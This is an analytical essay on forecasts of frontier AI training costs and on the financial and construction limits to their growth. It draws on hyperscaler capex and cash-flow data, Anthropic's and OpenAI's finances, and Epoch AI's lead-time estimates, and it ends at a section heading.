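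| Version | Starting cost | Growth (OOM a year) | Reaches $233 billion | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, all systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031–2036 |
| Naive, large systems only | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035–2071 |
| Adjusted, own judgement | $200 million, 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 | 2032–2065 |
| Adjusted, giving weight to others' views | $380 million, 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 | 2033–2062 |

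The last row was his best guess. Its starting cost is far above the $60 million that the naive trend implied for the start of 2025. He had good reason to raise it, because his main method gave a training cost of $3.2 million for PaLM, a large Google language model, while other researchers had estimated $9 million to $23 million.

Cottier first estimated the growth rate by combining the trend for all systems with the trend for large ones, which gave 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2035. He compared this with Alphabet's 2021 revenue of $258 billion and judged the chance of such spending to be more than 10% but no more than 50%, so he concluded that the rate had to be below 0.4.

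Next he took account of Cotra's two-year doubling time (0.15 OOM a year) and Lohn and Musser's argument that spending could not plausibly approach US GDP. He lowered the rate by 25% to 0.29 and rounded it to 0.3. For his final figure, he deferred more strongly to Cotra and halved the original 0.39 to 0.2. He wrote that the degree of adjustment was "entirely based on my intuition".

The adjusted forecast is therefore weak as independent evidence for a slowdown. Most of the gap between 2032 and 2040 comes from Cotra's judgement, which itself came from a guess about 2040, so the forecast and the guess largely reflect the same opinion.

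Cottier also meant 0.2 OOM a year as an average over the whole period until transformative AI. His forecast for a shorter span turned out to be more useful than this average. He expected growth to exceed 0.3 OOM a year at some point over a span of two to five years, once AI had a demonstrable effect on the economy.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier competitions. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

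Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster predicted $35 million for 2024, and that the median of their 95th-percentile answers was only $70 million. From the 2024 and 2050 medians she derived a doubling time of 8.4 years, or growth of about 9% a year, which implies a 2050 median of about $300 million. The other experts in the tournament tended to give forecasts closer to Cotra's, by about an order of magnitude.

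Many teams multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. They argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that better algorithms and cheaper chips would offset the growth of models. Some thought a shortage of training data would keep models small, or that companies had been spending for status. Participants who gave higher figures started from company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects. They expected competition to intensify and spending to rise as AI created more value.

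GPT-4's estimated training cost of $40 million exceeded the median forecast for 2024 within five months of the tournament's close. In 2025, Grok 4 exceeded the median forecast for 2050. The forecasters had stopped updating their answers a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which explains some of the error but not why so few of them allowed for a large surprise.

Their answers on AI capabilities erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines 38 resolved questions, which do not include the one on spending. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, neither individuals nor the group median beat an algorithm that simply extended the current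 trend. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities, for which extrapolation usually does well, so this result supports extrapolating AI spending only for short periods.

### Errors in level and errors in growth

A forecast can miss because it starts from the wrong cost or because it assumes the wrong growth. The four dollar forecasts compare as follows with the best public estimates:

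| Forecast | Largest run around the start of 2025 | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion | 1.4x |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million | 1.09x |
| Cottier, naive | $60 million | 3.1x |
| Cottier, best guess | $380 million | 1.6x |
| Public estimates | $500 million (Grok 4, July 2025) | about 3x (from GPT-4 to Grok 4) |

Extended from Minerva, the naive forecast gives about $7 million for GPT-4's release date and $99 million for Grok 4's, both too low by a factor of five to six. The gap barely changed in more than two years, so the growth rate was nearly right and almost all of the error comes from the starting cost. Moving the line up to pass through Grok 4 changes the date when it reaches $233 billion from 2032 to early 2031.

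Cottier's best guess had a very accurate starting level, but indirect evidence suggests that its growth rate of 1.6x a year has been too low so far. The rate is hard to test directly without cost estimates for later runs. However, if the cost of training runs had grown only 1.6x a year while OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills grew 3x to 4x, the runs' share of those bills would have had to fall very quickly.

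The long-run date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting cost. Correcting a fivefold error in the starting cost moves the naive date by about 18 months. Starting from Grok 4, assuming growth of 0.2 OOM a year instead of 0.49 moves it by about eight years, from early 2031 to late 2038.

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was within a factor of two or so of Grok 4's cost. She had also thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $2 million, and Cottier was 70% confident that no run in 2021 had cost more than $45 million. Unless much larger secret runs existed, Cotra's early figures were several times too high, and spending then grew faster than she expected and closed most of the gap. In 2022, after a fall in technology shares, she said that a $1 billion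 run by 2025 had become a little less likely.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander calls Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend. He attributes her late date for transformative AI mainly to her underestimate of algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. His verdict on spending is fair for the level reached in 2025, but too generous if it includes her forecast that spending would double every two years. Her starting point was high enough that the error won't show for a while. Her path gives about $2 billion for December 2026, within the $1.7 billion to $3 billion range given by extending the trend from Grok 4. For December 2027, her path gives $2.8 billion, while the trend gives $4 billion to $10 billion.

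### Analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure

Financial analysts have made the same kind of error over much shorter periods and with far better data. In September 2025, the analysts' consensus was that the large cloud companies would increase their capex by 19% in 2026. By October 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Together, they planned to spend up to $740 billion, about 80% more than the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for 2025. Growth of 19% would have brought their spending to $488 billion. The consensus may have covered a slightly different group of companies, but this could explain only a small part of the $250 billion difference.

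The companies also raised their own spending plans during the year. In February, Amazon had expected to spend about $200 billion and Google around $180 billion, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026).

The market research firm Dell'Oro made a similar mistake in forecasting capital spending on data centres worldwide. It found that spending grew 57% in 2025 to $726 billion, the fastest growth since its records began in 2014, and it now expects more than $1 trillion in 2026. A year earlier it had not expected spending to reach $1 trillion until 2029. That forecast implied growth of about 17% a year from the 2024 level of about $460 billion, close to the analysts' 19%. Dell'Oro and the analysts both assumed that unusually fast growth would quickly return to an ordinary rate.

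Higher prices explain part of the forecasting error. Dell'Oro analyst Baron Fung told Network World that memory costs had risen by double digits and that the hyperscalers attributed some of their extra capex to more expensive components. The analysts were therefore less wrong about physical computing capacity than about spending. Capex also covers far more than training, so these errors are only indirect evidence about the largest training runs.

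### Premature warnings or approaching limits

This record may show that forecasters usually predict a slowdown too early. The least accurate forecasts placed it at or near the date of writing, as the tournament teams did in 2022 and the analysts did in 2025. Human judgement seems to be biased in the same direction as early logistic fits. Forecasters can easily see why today's spending looks extravagant, but find it much harder to foresee the revenue or competition that will make a larger sum look reasonable.

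The other reading is that the limits are real and the forecasters only misjudged how far away they were. Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in frontier compute slowed at some point in the decade before its 2024 analysis, which fits Lohn and Musser's suspicion that the 3.4-month doubling had already ended. A ceiling near 1% of GDP also remains about as plausible as it was in 2020, because spending has not yet come close to testing it. In July 2025 the cost of the largest known run was still 2.7 orders of magnitude below $233 billion. Three years earlier the gap was about 4.1 orders of magnitude, if Minerva's true cost was five times Cottier's estimate.

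For the next year or two, the first reading has much better support. A forecaster who expects an immediate slowdown in training spending needs specific evidence, such as cancelled orders or falling budgets, because a general sense that growth is unsustainable has been a poor guide to timing. The same standard should apply to warnings from inside the industry. In Buckley's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*, Fung says the current level of investment raises the risk of overcapacity. He may be right, but his firm's previous forecast of slower growth was wrong by three years.

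The second reading becomes stronger over five years or more, and sooner for capex than for training runs. If the four largest companies raised their spending by 80% a year for three more years, they would spend $4.3 trillion in 2029, almost a fifth of the US GDP figure that Cottier used for his ceiling. The largest training run, growing at 3x a year, would still cost less than $100 billion by then.

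## Limits on the money: revenue, cash flow, borrowing and share of GDP

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more cash on capex than their businesses generated. Further growth in their AI investment therefore depends on whether lenders and shareholders will fund it. Capex is now close to the limit that forecasters had long expected. This limit affects the largest training runs less directly, through the price of computing and the capital that developers can raise.

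### How developers pay for training

A frontier developer rents most of the chips it trains on from a cloud company, usually under a contract lasting several years. In any one year, its budget has to satisfy

*compute spending = revenue − other costs + new equity + new debt + cash drawn from reserves*

New equity is money from investors who buy newly issued shares. The formula excludes the cloud company's capex because it only postpones the developer's payments. The cloud company has to fund that capex from its own cash flow, debt or share sales, and it counts on the developer's rent to recover the money.

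Spending can outgrow one source for a while by drawing on another, but it cannot outgrow all of them indefinitely. If spending grows by a factor g each year and a source of money grows by a smaller factor h, spending catches up with the source after

*years = ln(source ÷ spending) ÷ ln(g ÷ h)*

Even a very large source of money lasts only a short time, because the time spending takes to catch up with it grows with the logarithm of their ratio. If spending grows 3x a year and the source grows 1.2x, a source that starts at ten times spending lasts about 2.5 years, and one that starts at a hundred times spending lasts about five.

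Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, made a similar comparison for the money invested in developers. The total capital received by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was growing between 2.2x and 3.5x a year. On those trends, the three companies would have received about $780 billion by July 2027, equal to over 60% of all US venture capital under management. By July 2030 the total would be $23 trillion, more than all sovereign wealth funds hold, and by 2033 it would exceed the world's wealth.

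Developers have already moved beyond venture capital. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. That is more than the $62 billion OpenAI had received in total by September 2025. Stock and bond markets are large enough to delay the funding limit by several years, but their investors can see a company's accounts and sell its shares on any trading day.

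### Hyperscaler capex overtakes cash flow

Capex at the five hyperscalers has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, and came to nearly $500 billion in 2025. Continuing the trend gives $770 billion for 2026. The four largest, excluding Oracle, plan to spend up to $740 billion. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that their third-quarter capex exceeded $210 billion, up 84% on a year earlier. Oracle's spending will probably put the five slightly above the trend, so capex growth had not slowed by the autumn of 2026.

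Operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment, has grown much more slowly than capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the five companies' filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew 23% a year and capex grew 70%, so the ratio of operating cash flow to capex shrank by a factor of 1.38 (1.70 ÷ 1.23) each year.

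The lines for capex and cash flow cross around the third quarter of 2026, which implies that cash flow was about 2.9 times capex when the fitted period began (ln 2.9 ÷ ln 1.38 is 3.3 years). Starting with twice as much cash flow would have delayed the crossing by only about two years.

Epoch AI also estimated a crossing date for each company. The quarterly results that followed allow a first check:

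| Company | Crossing date on trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The results, from the Chinese business report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), add up to about −$26 billion. Oracle's free cash flow had turned negative earlier. The company reported −$23.7 billion with its last fiscal-year results and plans to raise about $40 billion from debt and new shares, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”* (鲍 and 张). Aggregate free cash flow therefore turned negative when the trend implied, and Alphabet and Meta went negative two to four quarters early.

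One quarter is weak evidence about the individual companies. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up an inventory of its in-house AI chips for sale, and Meta's free cash flow would have stayed positive with 7% less capex. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, and Epoch AI found that seasonal adjustment delays the aggregate crossing by about a quarter. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

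All five companies remain profitable despite the negative free cash flow, because they count a data centre's cost against profits gradually over its life. Meta still holds over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But with free cash flow negative, the group can no longer fund faster growth from its own operations.

Operating cash flow could grow faster as customers pay to use the new data centres. Third-quarter revenue grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. Epoch AI's extrapolation does not account for such returns. But even if operating cash flow grew 46% a year, twice its past rate, capex growing at 70% would still outpace it.

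The rating agency S&P expects free cash flow at six large AI investors, including SpaceX, to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029, according to 王's report. Free cash flow can recover only if capex at some point grows more slowly than operating cash flow. Unless growth in operating cash flow accelerates enormously, S&P's forecast therefore implies that capex growth will slow before 2029.

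Expectations for 2027 fit either path. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion from the four largest companies is likely, which would be growth of about 37%. 王 quotes an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion, which would be growth of nearly 80%.

### How far borrowing can carry the growth

Hyperscalers have turned to the bond market to fill the gap. The Bank of England estimates that their AI-related bond issuance will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all issuance by companies with investment-grade credit ratings (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion.

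A simple projection shows how quickly the need for outside money would grow. Suppose that the five companies' capex and operating cash flow are both $800 billion in 2026 and then follow Epoch AI's trends. In billions of dollars:

| Year | Capex, +70% a year | Operating cash flow, +23% a year | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 2027 | 1,360 | 984 | 376 |
| 2028 | 2,312 | 1,210 | 1,102 |
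| 2029 | 3,930 | 1,489 | 2,441 |

The amount for 2027 looks manageable, since it is only slightly more than the bonds issued in 2026. If bond issuance doubled every year, it would just about cover the gap through 2029. By then hyperscalers would be issuing bonds equal to almost two-thirds of today's investment-grade market. They could also sell shares, use up their cash, or cut dividends and share buybacks, none of which the table includes.

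The slowdown could be abrupt once investors stop increasing their contribution, even if they don't reduce it. If they provided at most $400 billion a year, capex would still grow 70% in 2027, but only 18% in 2028 and 17% in 2029. Capex would then grow more slowly than the companies' cash flow, and a log plot of capex would show a kink.

Lenders may also charge higher interest rates before they reach any limit on how much they will lend. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, suggests that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. Government bond yields were already near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. The report calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is more likely to spread to others. Much of the borrowing goes through special-purpose companies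 that hyperscalers support with leases and guarantees, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much a hyperscaler would owe if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

The Bank's warning is best read as evidence of how a slowdown could happen. A fall in expected AI revenue would raise borrowing costs for many companies at once, because they share lenders and guarantees. The Bank did not predict a collapse, and it expects AI companies' financing needs to rise further in 2027.

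Shareholders have begun to react to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after its third-quarter results, and Meta's fell 7%. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Phillips points out that selling these shares could dilute existing shareholders, while borrowing would add expense and risk.

### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

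Revenue is the only source in the budget formula that can grow as fast as training spending, and at Anthropic it has recently grown faster. The company's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to the stock-market filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times that of the same period in 2025 (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026).

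Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose only 4.3-fold over the same period, falling from about 170% of revenue to 57%. Investors were paying for much of Anthropic's computing in early 2025, but by 2026 its revenue could cover all of it, with money left for other costs.

The improvement stopped in the third quarter. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, and compute costs rose from about 55% of revenue in the first half of the year to 58%. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company cited its expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

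Growth of 47% a quarter is still about 4.7x a year, slightly faster than the growth of Anthropic's compute bill. The slowdown may also be temporary. Epoch AI had earlier noticed that Anthropic's revenue growth seemed to have slowed from 10x a year to 7x since July 2025, but third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it was a year before.

Anthropic is counting on revenue to keep growing fast to meet its commitments. It disclosed about $895 billion of future spending in a filing, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

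Of the $895 billion in commitments, $70 billion falls due within twelve months, which is roughly a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue growth slowed to 10% a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $87 billion over those twelve months, and the payments due would equal 80% of it. The company could cover them, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before its listing, but the slowdown would give it good reason to stop adding commitments at the recent pace.

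The $70 billion also gives a floor for spending growth. It is about 1.8 times the annualised third-quarter compute bill, well below the recent growth rate of 4x a year. Anthropic can buy more capacity at short notice, so fast growth could continue, but the floor does not guarantee it.

### OpenAI's plans and its stalled revenue

OpenAI has revised its compute plans several times in about a year. It had signed agreements worth more than $1 trillion with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and others, as 秦 (2026) reports in *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出*. In February 2026 it gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030. In July it raised this to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.

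An OpenAI presentation from July put compute and infrastructure spending at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that this figure and the $600 billion figure from February may cover different categories, so part of the increase may not be real.

Even the highest of these plans implies a marked slowdown. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. From that base, a five-year total of $856 billion requires growth of about 1.65x a year, and a total of $600 billion requires 1.45x. If spending kept tripling each year, as it has recently, the total would be $6 trillion. OpenAI has lately revised its plans upwards, so growth could exceed 1.65x.

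The July presentation showed total cash burn of $278 billion through 2030, less than the $305 billion projected in May, although the compute plan was larger. Stan explains that spending can rise while burn falls because partners finance much of the building. This shifts the financial strain to companies such as Oracle, whose own free cash flow is negative.

Since then, OpenAI's finances have worsened. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters but then stalled. At the end of November, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below plan, according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's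 disappointing debut* (2026). The company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering the amount and the valuation.

Two flat months after a poorly received model do not establish a trend, and each company can calculate annualised revenue in its own way. The stall still matters because OpenAI expects revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and costs followed the plan, OpenAI's cash burn in 2027 would be about $95 billion instead of the planned $40 billion. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would cover the year, but OpenAI would then have to find new investors or cut its spending, and compute is its largest adjustable cost.

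Anthropic's case shows that revenue can overtake a compute bill growing 4x a year, but OpenAI's shows that a plan that depends on tripling revenue soon runs into trouble when growth pauses.

### AI investment as a share of the economy

Revenue, debt and equity all come from a finite economy. World GDP is about $111 trillion a year, so AI capex approaching $1 trillion is close to 1% of it. The same capex is a little over 3% of US GDP, but the burden on the United States is smaller than that because some of the data centres are elsewhere.

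Earlier investment booms give a rough sense of scale. The economic historian B. R. Mitchell estimated that British railway investment peaked at around 7% of national income in 1847. Capital spending by US telecom companies peaked at a little over 1% of GDP in 2000. In 2025, the investor Paul Kedrosky concluded in *Honey, AI Capex Is Eating the Economy* that AI capex had passed the telecom peak as a share of GDP.

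AI capex could slightly more than double before it matched the railway peak relative to the US economy. At 70% growth a year, that would take about a year and a half. The railway boom shows that a rich country can devote that large a share of its income to one technology, at least briefly.

AI hardware has to pay for itself sooner than railways did. Alphabet depreciates its servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure, over six years, whereas a railway line can last for generations. Both earlier booms ended badly for investors, and annual investment fell by more than half within about three years of the peak. Most forecasts use slowdown curves that level off or keep rising, so they leave out the possibility of a similar fall.

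### Why 1% of GDP for one run is a convention

Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP for a single training run is based on a comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Those were government programmes with no customers, while a training run can earn back its cost. Investors could fund a run at 2% or 3% of GDP if they expected it to be profitable, but they might not fund one even at 0.5%.

The exact percentage of GDP set as the ceiling also matters little while spending is growing fast. If spending on the largest run grew 3.5x a year, raising the ceiling from 1% to 3% of GDP would delay reaching it by less than eleven months. Faster economic growth would matter even less. If GDP grew 10% a year for five years instead of 3%, a ceiling fixed as a share of GDP would be 39% higher, and spending would reach it about three months later.

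The choice of cost measure has a much larger effect. If the amortised cost of a three-month run is 6% of its hardware's purchase price, a run with an amortised cost of $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP, would need some $5 trillion of hardware. A six-month run would need half as much, still several times global AI capex in 2026. Applying the 1% cap to amortised cost therefore assumes that a vast amount of capex has already taken place. If the cap applies to the purchase price instead, the amortised cost of a three-month run would be only about $18 billion.

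Capex is thus likely to meet an economy-wide limit long before the largest run costs 1% of GDP.

### The case for a much higher ceiling

GATE, the economic model of AI automation, suggests that the economy could afford to spend far more on AI. In the model, the optimal investment today is about $25 trillion, which is 23% of world product and roughly 25 times current AI capex. The figure is so high because workers earn more than half of the world's income, so machines able to do a large share of their work would be worth tens of trillions of dollars every year. It would then be worth giving up consumption now to get such machines sooner.

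If this is even partly right, present spending is far too low, and a ceiling of a few per cent of GDP comes more from investors' doubts than from a shortage of resources. Each visible success in automating work would weaken those doubts and raise the ceiling. As a small example, Anthropic's revenue persuaded public investors to put $81 billion into the company.

However, the $25 trillion is a poor guide to what companies will spend. The model calculates the best outcome for the economy as a whole, and by default it treats the returns to AI as known. A company deciding whether to build a data centre would pay the full cost but receive only part of the benefit. Competitors may push its prices down, and it does not know whether the next AI model will be much more useful than the last.

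Uncertainty gives even an optimistic investor a reason to commit in stages. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that when spending cannot be undone, the option to wait for more information has value. Suppose a $100 billion computing cluster has a 30% chance of returning $400 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Building it at once has an expected profit of $20 billion. If a $10 billion trial could first show whether the cluster would succeed, the investor would build it only if it would, and the expected profit would be 0.3 × ($400 billion − $100 billion) − $10 billion, or $80 billion.

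But if a rival took half of the prize during the trial, the expected profit from waiting would fall to $20 billion, the same as from building at once. The dispute is therefore partly about how much a developer loses by being late. Many people in the industry believe the loss is very large, which would explain why they build long before demand is certain.

Actual contracts often commit money in stages. Of the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025, investors paid $10 billion at first and the rest later, and $20 billion depended on the company's restructuring. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. Other obligations are much harder to cancel and have become very large. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September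 2026.

If every stage succeeds and investors make the next one three times larger, staged investment still grows exponentially. But staging makes growth depend on recent results, so one disappointing stage can halt it even if the long-run case for AI is sound.

### When returns fail to justify the cost

In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) asks what would happen if costs kept growing and productivity did not keep up. He starts from the cost of the hardware behind GPT-4 and extends the trend to $500 billion for one leading company in 2030. He assumes five such companies, which would bring AI investment to $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035.

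Martens describes these sums as 7% and 160% of world GDP. The second figure is right, but the first should be about 1.7%, which is $2.5 trillion out of a world GDP of $143 trillion. The 7% is the share of total world investment. At 1.7% of GDP, the 2030 sum looks affordable by the standard of earlier booms. Spending 160% of world GDP in 2035 is still impossible, so on this path the trend must break in the first half of the 2030s.

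Martens also estimates what it would take for AI investment to break even. If digital companies invest $1 trillion and this raises productivity by 3% in the other 90% of the economy, GDP rises by 2.7%. To recover their money, the companies would need an economy of $37 trillion if they captured the entire gain, or about $74 trillion if they captured half. The latter is nearly all of the advanced economies' combined GDP of $75 trillion. He concludes that $1 trillion of investment is a credible choke point.

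AI capex reached almost that level in 2026, but the calculation is strict because it compares the whole investment with a single year of benefits. If the productivity gain lasted five years, about as long as the servers, a gain of 0.6% would be enough. On the other hand, Martens counts all the money that digital companies capture as profit, although they also have to pay for staff and electricity. Companies also invest this much every year, so each year's investment needs its own productivity gain.

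He thinks AI investment could freeze or economic growth could accelerate, but considers an outcome between the two more likely, with better hardware and algorithms easing the pressure on costs. He also expects spending to continue for a while beyond what returns justify, because governments treat AI as a matter of national security and no large company wants to be the first to cut back.

In 2024, Martens noted that investors marked down the shares of companies that showed any sign of slowing their AI investment. By October 2026, investors were rewarding restraint in spending cash. Alphabet and Meta lost value after reporting record capex and negative free cash flow, while investors responded favourably to Microsoft, which still had positive free cash flow.

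## Limits on building speed

Even with unlimited money, developers would have to wait for computing capacity. A developer that needs a thousand chips can rent them within days, but one that needs ten million depends on new data centres, power plants and chip factories. Edelman and Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, forecast a slowdown for this reason in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). They estimate that each tenfold rise in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, measured from planning a new AI model to deploying it.

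### Lead times at each level of spending

Edelman and Ho asked which task holds a developer up at each level of investment, and how long that task takes:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
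| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lower estimates are based on ordinary commercial experience. Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a time, enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers that need tens of thousands of chips usually have to buy them, and Meta took six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster.

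The upper estimates involve more judgement. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Edelman and Ho chose a figure near the low end because they expect demand from AI to remove some obstacles. For a new chip factory, they started with the construction time of TSMC's plant in Arizona, about three years, and added time for permits and other preparation.

They summarise the table as lead times rising by roughly one year per tenfold increase in investment. But when they discuss how they might be wrong, they say the rise could be "4 months instead of 8 months", which implies a central estimate of eight months. A straight line fitted to the table's midpoints, with renting placed at $30 million, has a slope of about one year. Without the new chip factory, the slope falls to about nine months. The one-year estimate therefore depends heavily on the chip factory, which is the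 largest investment and the one developers have the least experience with.

### From $15 billion to $1 trillion

Edelman and Ho apply the estimate to OpenAI, which they credit with over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. Direct extrapolation from mid-2025 gives

*years to $1 trillion = log(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ log(2.2) = 5.3*

or late 2030. With longer lead times, they expect the company to get there around 2035.

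They did not publish enough detail for a reader to reproduce the second date. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay the date by only 1.8 years, to the second half of 2032. They say that the delays accumulate, but give no formula and do not state the size of each investment round.

One assumption that comes close is that OpenAI invests in rounds that each multiply its compute by 2.2. Each round starts when the previous one ends, and lasts one year plus whatever lead time the growth since 2025 has added:

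| Compute stock reached | Date by extrapolation | Date with lead times | Length of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 | 1.0 years |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 | 1.3 years |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 | 1.7 years |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 | 2.0 years |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 | 2.4 years |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 | (part of a round) |

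Annual growth falls from 2.2x in the first round to 1.4x in the fifth and keeps falling, but the stock never reaches a ceiling. The stock would reach $1 trillion in mid-2033 with eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and in early 2032 with four months.

The result depends as much on the starting growth rate as on the lead times. Edelman and Ho derived a growth rate of 2.2x a year from OpenAI's compute spending, which they put at about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. They then applied this rate to the company's stock of compute, although spending and stock can grow at different rates. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's compute spending grows 3x a year. At that rate, the extrapolation reaches $1 trillion in spring 2029, and adding lead times delays this to late 2031.

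The forecast also concerns a developer's whole stock of compute. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep raising training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of the stock. If so, a slowdown in the stock might not affect the largest runs until some time between September 2026 and September 2027.

### Whether investors wait for results

More than half of the delay in the table comes from the assumption that each round waits for the one before. Suppose OpenAI kept increasing its orders 2.2x a year without waiting for earlier ones to arrive. Its orders would grow tenfold every 2.9 years, and each tenfold increase would add one year to the lead time. The stock would then take 3.9 years to grow tenfold, or 1.8x a year. That is slower than before but still exponential, and it leads to $1 trillion in the second half of 2032.

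Longer lead times therefore lower the growth rate only once if investors do not wait to see returns, but the rate keeps falling if they do. Edelman and Ho expect them to wait, for the reasons given earlier for staged investment. They point to early 2024, when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure and met with disbelief from investors and chip manufacturers. They concede that investors might learn to judge returns sooner, for example from benchmarks that better predict a model's economic value.

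Construction records suggest that the largest builders have not waited to learn what one site would earn before starting a much larger one. In Epoch AI's timeline of individual sites, Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana first appears in December 2024, ten months before Prometheus, the company's previous giant site, had any computing capacity. xAI's Colossus 2 first appears at the end of February 2025, a little over four months before the company released Grok 4.

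This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company can put up a building before it decides how many chips to install, and some of the commitment may still depend on results. But lenders and shareholders do not seem to have held back construction so far. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

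### How quickly companies build

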